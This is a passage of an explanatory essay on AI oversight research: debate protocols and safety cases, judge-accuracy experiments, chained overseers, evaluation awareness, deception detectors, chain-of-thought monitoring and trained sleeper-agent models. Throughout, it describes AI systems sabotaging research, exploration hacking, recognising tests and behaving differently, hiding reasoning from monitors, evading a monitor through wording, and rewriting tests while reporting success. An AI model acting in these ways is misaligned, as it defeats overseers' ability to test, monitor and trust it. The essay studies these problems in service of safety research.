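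In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can check it. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can benefit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, but an obfuscated argument succeeds because nobody knows where the flaw is.

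The drawback is that Bob can use the same estimates against a true argument of this form. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims can't change the conclusion much. More exactly, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be a small number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could mean that one step is always wrong. Without stability, the protocol tends to reject true conclusions along with false ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider safe but less useful. (They had to correct the definition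 of stability after three of them found an error in an earlier version of the theorem.)

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound in the proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

The theorem even yields an estimate of reliability without ground truth. If Bob plays as well as the proof says he can, then

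share of Alice's answers that are correct ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (Alice's average reward − η)

where d is the number of rounds of splitting and η is a small allowance for Bob's imperfections. With ρ = 2, d = 3 and η = 0.002, an average reward of 0.06 means that at least 93% of her answers are correct. But a Bob who plays badly lets Alice collect the same reward with false answers. The final step also still goes to human judgement, which the theorem treats as the truth.

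### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims.

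The developer must show that the agent has become good at the debate game, so that neither debater could do much better by playing differently. A proof could establish that good strategies exist within realistic limits on computing power, and the developer can check whether rewards have stopped rising. But rewards also stop rising under exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them. One possible test is to hold one debater, Alice, fixed and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. This test needs no answer key, but it works only if Bob is trying to win, and Bob may be a copy of the same model. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

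Skill at the debate game must also imply honesty, which Buhl and colleagues take to mean giving correct answers. Since nobody can check the answers directly, they compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Researchers could prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but showing that the process itself finds the truth is harder. They could use trial debates in fields like mathematics to measure how often human judges are right, and elsewhere they could at least look for known biases. Buhl and colleagues concede that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is too much. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch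 would miss this. Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence yet that the relevant arguments are stable.

To keep the agent honest once it is in use, Buhl and colleagues would keep holding debates about its answers and actions and training it on the results. As evidence, the developer would show that it has set this up properly and updates the agent often enough. This works only if the agent can't do serious harm between updates. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for settings where a single mistake could be disastrous, but no argument.

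The remaining claim is that the setting tolerates some errors. The agent works in a sealed data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends out something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if it survives several further debates. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible. If at most 0.1% of the agent's actions are wrong, a run of 10,000 actions would contain at most about 10 bad ones on average, so the developer has to show, by working through possible attacks, that sabotage would take many more. The agent might still slant its papers slightly over many runs, or its copies might find a way to coordinate despite the resets. The 0.1% figure also depends on the earlier claims, so if the judges are systematically wrong, this calculation is wrong too.

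Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They offer the sketch mainly as a guide to the research still needed.

### Do judges reach true verdicts?

Recent experiments on debate give mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five judges wrong. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one.

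AI judges gained less. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this. In the study, one model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two,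 neither was true. After a single critique, further rounds of argument made almost no difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge. This is good advice for programming problems, but the test requires an answer key.

The form of the exchange also affects how well judges do. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced debate with a procedure in which the two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with it on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer sharply lowered AI judges' accuracy on claims about Covid-19 and the climate. Debate was more robust, although speaking order could affect the verdict.

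Judges also respond to things unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study used only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, two in each order, so differences between the stories may explain some of that gap.

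Most of these experiments tested judges without training the debaters to win. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that models trained by debate exploit flaws in their grading less than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's verdicts. They also cite work in which training with a weak judge made models better at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge.

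In all the experiments on judges' accuracy, the researchers knew the right answers because they needed them to score the verdicts. The results, like a judge's measured error rates, may not carry over to questions nobody can settle.

### Who checks the judge?

A judge that checks another judge needs checking too, which starts a regress. The safety case has this problem in several places. People can't rule on every training debate, so a model imitates their rulings. Someone then has to show that the model imitates them faithfully and that the people's rulings were right.

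The regress gets longer if AI systems take over safety research. In one plan, people first establish that an AI agent isn't secretly working against them. That agent then helps them assess a slightly more capable successor, which helps assess the one after that, and people gradually hand over more of the work.

Human judgement may be systematically flawed on the tasks that matter most. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it a chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as its answers to questions about honesty, and judge how much these reveal about its behaviour when the stakes are high. People cannot reliably grade such judgements, so an agent trained on their grades may learn, like the human simulator, to give the answers they would accept. This could happen without any agent trying to deceive them.

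Combining the evidence is also difficult, because studies can share a false assumption. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new system is dangerous, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study had a 90% chance of finding a safe system safe and a 30% chance of finding a dangerous one safe. If the studies are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they will find any system safe. The chance of danger is then about 1 in 5. Even if all ten studies were done carefully and honestly, a reviewer who overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident that the system is safe. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions, just as AI judges share errors.

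In 1986 the philosopher William Alston called a related problem epistemic circularity. Suppose somebody argues that eyesight is reliable because it has usually been right, and knows it was right from having looked. Nobody could accept these premises without already trusting their eyes, even though the argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense of having its conclusion among its premises. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if eyesight is in fact reliable. But a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball in the same way, by using it to confirm its past predictions. Similarly, when an AI system helps to check the evidence for its own reliability, the check may come out well whether or not the system is trustworthy.

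Defenders of the chain can reply that people often extend trust in small steps. If each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the predecessor should be able to understand and check most of what it does. People then need firm evidence of their own only about the first agent, and no one has to assess a vastly superior system directly.

This is a reasonable plan, but errors can build up along the chain. If each of 20 handovers has a 98% chance of succeeding, given that the previous ones did, the chance that all of them succeed is only 67%. Raising the chance for each handover to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 98%, but nobody could measure a 99.9% success rate without an outside standard. Small steps in capability also don't guarantee small changes in behaviour, because a successor may gain one new ability that defeats many old checks at once.

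Physics has produced reliable knowledge through a long chain of fallible judgements. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travels through an aether, and experiments eventually corrected them. A chain of AI overseers could recover from mistakes in the same way, provided that something other than the previous overseer's opinion can expose a bad handover before the new system can do serious harm.

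## Assuming that a system behaves in use as it did under test

Testing a new system before relying on it is an obvious way to expose a bad handover. If the system is mistaken but not deceptive, the results should carry over to similar work, because its errors may vary by subject but don't depend on whether anyone is checking. A deceptive system may answer well only where people check, in which case the checked answers don't represent the rest.

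Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, and people tell it in advance which 200 they will check. A mistaken system that is wrong 10% of the time will get about 20 of the 200 wrong, so the estimate will be about right. A strategic system can get all 200 right and 1,000 of the others wrong. The usual statistical formula then puts its error rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, although the true rate is 10%. Checking 2,000 announced answers would lower that limit to 0.15%, making people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

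In a similar case, US regulators accused Volkswagen in 2015 of selling diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, with instruments that worked as well there as in a laboratory. No such instrument exists for measuring the accuracy of answers that people can't check.

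### Evaluation awareness

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal account of the problem for alignment, roughly whether a system pursues the aims its developers intended, but the argument applies equally to reliability. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal Z that carries information about the test E, meaning that the mutual information I(Z; E) is greater than zero.

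A system can behave differently in use than it did under test without knowing that it was being tested. Santos-Grueiro imagines an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in use they are missing half the time. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. A second steers by the guardrails and fails without them. A third minimizes its steps and follows the safe path only when the guardrails are present. All three do well in the tests. The second is fragile and the third is strategic, but their test records don't distinguish them.

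Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis about a system that predicts exactly the same test records as the truth does. The main theorem says that this set contains more than one hypothesis under three conditions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible systems include some whose behaviour can depend on signs of a test.
3. Two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

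No test that follows the same protocol can then tell those two systems apart. To prove this, write π for a system's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each response. The probability of a test record is

P(record) = Σ P(z) × ∏ P(promptᵢ | history) × π(responseᵢ | history, z)

where the sum runs over the possible signals z and the product over the steps of the test. The evaluator determines the prompts. If two systems have the same π in every tested situation, they give every record the same probability, and no way of scoring the records can separate them. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that such conditional behaviour can actually occur.

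### What the theorem adds

The theorem assumes that two such systems exist, which nearly assumes its conclusion. The proof also doesn't use evaluation awareness, since it works just as well for two systems that ignore every sign of a test and answer one untested question differently. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this, writing that such pairs exist simply because tests are finite, and doesn't present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. As mathematics, the theorem adds little to the point that nobody can test everything.

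Evaluation awareness can also make a test sample unrepresentative. A factory can test only some of its light bulbs, but these are a fair sample because it can choose them at random and being chosen doesn't affect how long a bulb lasts. This reasoning fails if the object under test responds to being chosen, and a larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

Overseers can restore the fair sample for some purposes by waiting until the system has answered before choosing what to check, as in the random audits of AI agents. But for some questions, it is clear from the subject that nobody can check the answer, and a system can learn to treat those questions differently. An audit also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm from a single action.

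The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a system can behave:

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

Here R is whether the system is under test or in use, both equally likely, and V is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Suppose the signal is a single hint that points to the right one of the two a certain share of the time:

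| How often the hint is right | Information, I(Z; R) | Largest difference the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 2 points |
| 60% | 0.020 | 20 points |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51 points |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86 points |

So realistic tests are worth having even if they aren't perfect. But overseers can't easily measure how much a system notices. They can ask it to guess whether it is under test, but it may notice more than it reports. The formula also limits only the overall difference, and even a tiny difference can be dangerous. If one real task in 10,000 involves live control of a power grid and no test does, a system could misbehave on every such task while V stayed at 0.0001.

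Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of press coverage, OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise a test, and inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal one. Ordinary training may contribute to this. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that a model more often mentioned being evaluated as its capability training continued.

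### Validating a deception detector

Santos-Grueiro argues that overseers need evidence beyond a system's inputs and outputs. They might look inside the system for signs of deception, much as researchers used the unsupervised probes to look for truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine what it would take to trust a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give somebody a false belief to achieve something. A model that is mistaken, or that repeats a falsehood out of habit, isn't deceptive in this sense.

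Measuring how often a deception detector is right requires cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the cases they need. A detector that does well on test cases unlike those it meets in use could be badly misleading. Suppose an overseer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being deceptive, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate doesn't flag it. If the detector catches 95% of deceptive systems, the chance of deception falls to about 1%. If it caught 95% in tests on a different kind of case but catches only 30% of real deceivers, the chance falls only to 15%.

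### Why the cases are hard to label

Some deceptive behaviour involves no plan. Smith and colleagues classify deception on a scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner will think. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and a detector for scheming AI has to catch this kind of deception. Changing the situation can help distinguish a habit from a plan. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

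Other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It is harder to tell here whether the model was hiding its reasons or had simply acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

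Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model's false statements are lies. Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a part in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this response dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's lies rather than lying to the user.

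Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. The newer, larger models rated most types of MASK prompt as unconvincing, and as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote the MASK prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. The prompts may therefore test how a model behaves when it can detect that the situation is invented.

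The prompt in an early version of another test stated that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon, and it required a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. This looks more like an awkward refusal than an attempt to deceive.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini instructions that said it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it claimed to be Qwen. When they told it to stop role-playing, it rarely went back to calling itself Gemini. The same request almost always worked after the MASK stories, and it also worked if the instructions had said "pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was honest.

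It may be unclear how to label an answer even when the story is clear. In another MASK prompt, the model works for a church whose staff know that it has rodents. When a visitor asks about them, the model admits to a minor pest problem but makes up a claim that the pests stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the answer honest because the model hadn't denied the one fact the benchmark was checking.

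To call a statement a strategic lie, one has to know what the speaker believes and wants. With animals, people can often assume the want is food or safety and infer the beliefs from the actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with people, whose behaviour fits many combinations of aims and mistakes.

### Ways around the problem

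Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these obstacles and think most are useful but none is enough. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic lies, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is still unclear whether lines in a story should count.

Another approach is to study agents that act as well as talk. If a coding agent rewrites the tests and then reports that its program passes them all, its actions contradict its words. This is better evidence than two contradictory statements, because those don't show which one the model believed. But real incidents have many possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues expect most of them to be habits that training happened to reward.

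Researchers could also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but they argue that nobody could currently show that it had worked, and that a company would want such evidence before it stopped using a valuable system because the detector raised an alarm.

They also propose a way to validate a detector without labelling any individual statement. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, so each should win half the time. If one of them gets the detector and starts winning more often, the detector must be providing useful information, but that information could be trivial. In the party game Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector that only identified the werewolves would also help. Even a good result would concern lies told in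 a game, which may be another form of role-play.

All these approaches assume that the system contains something to detect. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often play a particular kind of attack without having any component that represents it, because it chooses each move by a fresh search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in the system's behaviour with no common mechanism behind it. We would then have no particular reason to expect a detector that works on known cases to work on new ones.

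### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This can make labelling much easier, because a model that writes down a plan to deceive leaves little doubt about its intent. The chain of thought is also useful for everyday monitoring. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning to check for cheating on programming tasks. This could work far better than looking only at the other model's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

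The identifying assumption is that the written reasoning reflects the reasoning the system used. A written plan to deceive is strong evidence even if the assumption holds only some of the time. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence, because its value depends on how likely a deceptive system would be to write one. A system can keep its plans out of the text if it can reason without writing the reasoning down, or if it can control what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended using this evidence alongside other safety methods and warned that it might be fragile.

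OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some reason for optimism in March 2026, reporting that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. But by December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report the same in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's report.

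Some of the figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do these things, the tests don't show how often they do them unasked.

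OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without writing their reasoning down if they predict text better before any further training. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If they are right, ordinary progress will weaken this evidence even if no model tries to hide anything.

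Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training penalises bad behaviour in the reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning the behaviour without giving it up. Developers can cause this by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that Anthropic unintentionally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

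A model's reasoning may become less informative even if only its final answer is penalised. In the small experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model penalised only when its final answer mentioned a form of cheating also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

Training might also repair the evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels or monitor and rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The method made all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. But reasoning can predict an answer without being the real reason for it. If a model always wrote the same false excuse before the same bad action, its reasoning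 would be very informative. Similarly, consistently swapped answers could score as well as honest ones in peer prediction.

Written reasoning is therefore a risky source of labels for other detectors. Suppose 100 systems are deceptive and 60 of them write down their plans. Researchers who rely on the text will label the other 40 honest. A detector that responds only when a system writes about deception will appear to catch every deceiver, but it will actually catch only 60%. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for 2025 models but expect them to become less dependable as models do more without writing it down.

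### Models trained to deceive

Researchers can also create deceptive models on purpose, so they know in advance which ones a detector should flag. Smith and colleagues discuss a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase was present. The misbehaviour survived standard safety training. A model can therefore behave well in tests that lack the trigger and still misbehave in use when the trigger appears.

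Training test models to deceive doesn't show how often deception arises unprompted. If researchers train 50 of 100 models to deceive, they have chosen the proportion themselves. It is also unclear whether these models deceive in the relevant sense. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that responds to a trigger phrase has a strategy or only a reflex, and some later work suggests it is a reflex. Training rewards particular outputs, and a reflex may be the easiest way to produce them. A detector could then learn to recognise the reflex but fail to detect planned deception.

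A more ambitious approach is to give a model a known belief and then train it to say the opposite. To instill the belief, researchers can train the model on many documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. But they still have to check whether the model believes the claim, using the same methods they would use on any other model. These checks have had mixed results, and the training is more likely to fail when the claim is implausible.

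Models trained to lie often confess as soon as someone asks, which a capable deceiver presumably wouldn't do. Researchers can train them not to confess, but then can't check what the models believe by asking. They could instead choose a belief that affects the model's other behavior. For instance, a model that has learned to believe its user is a woman, and not to say so, may still write to the user differently. This limits the experiments to beliefs with visible effects, and the model may still only be acting as if it holds the belief.

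These models are most useful for finding detectors that don't work. If a detector misses crude deception that researchers trained into a model, nobody should rely on it to catch subtler forms. A detector that catches many kinds of trained deception, including kinds its designers didn't know about, deserves more confidence. But every model in such a test deceives because somebody trained it to. A system that learned to deceive because deception happened to earn a high reward might work differently inside, and the detector's test results wouldn't show whether it does.
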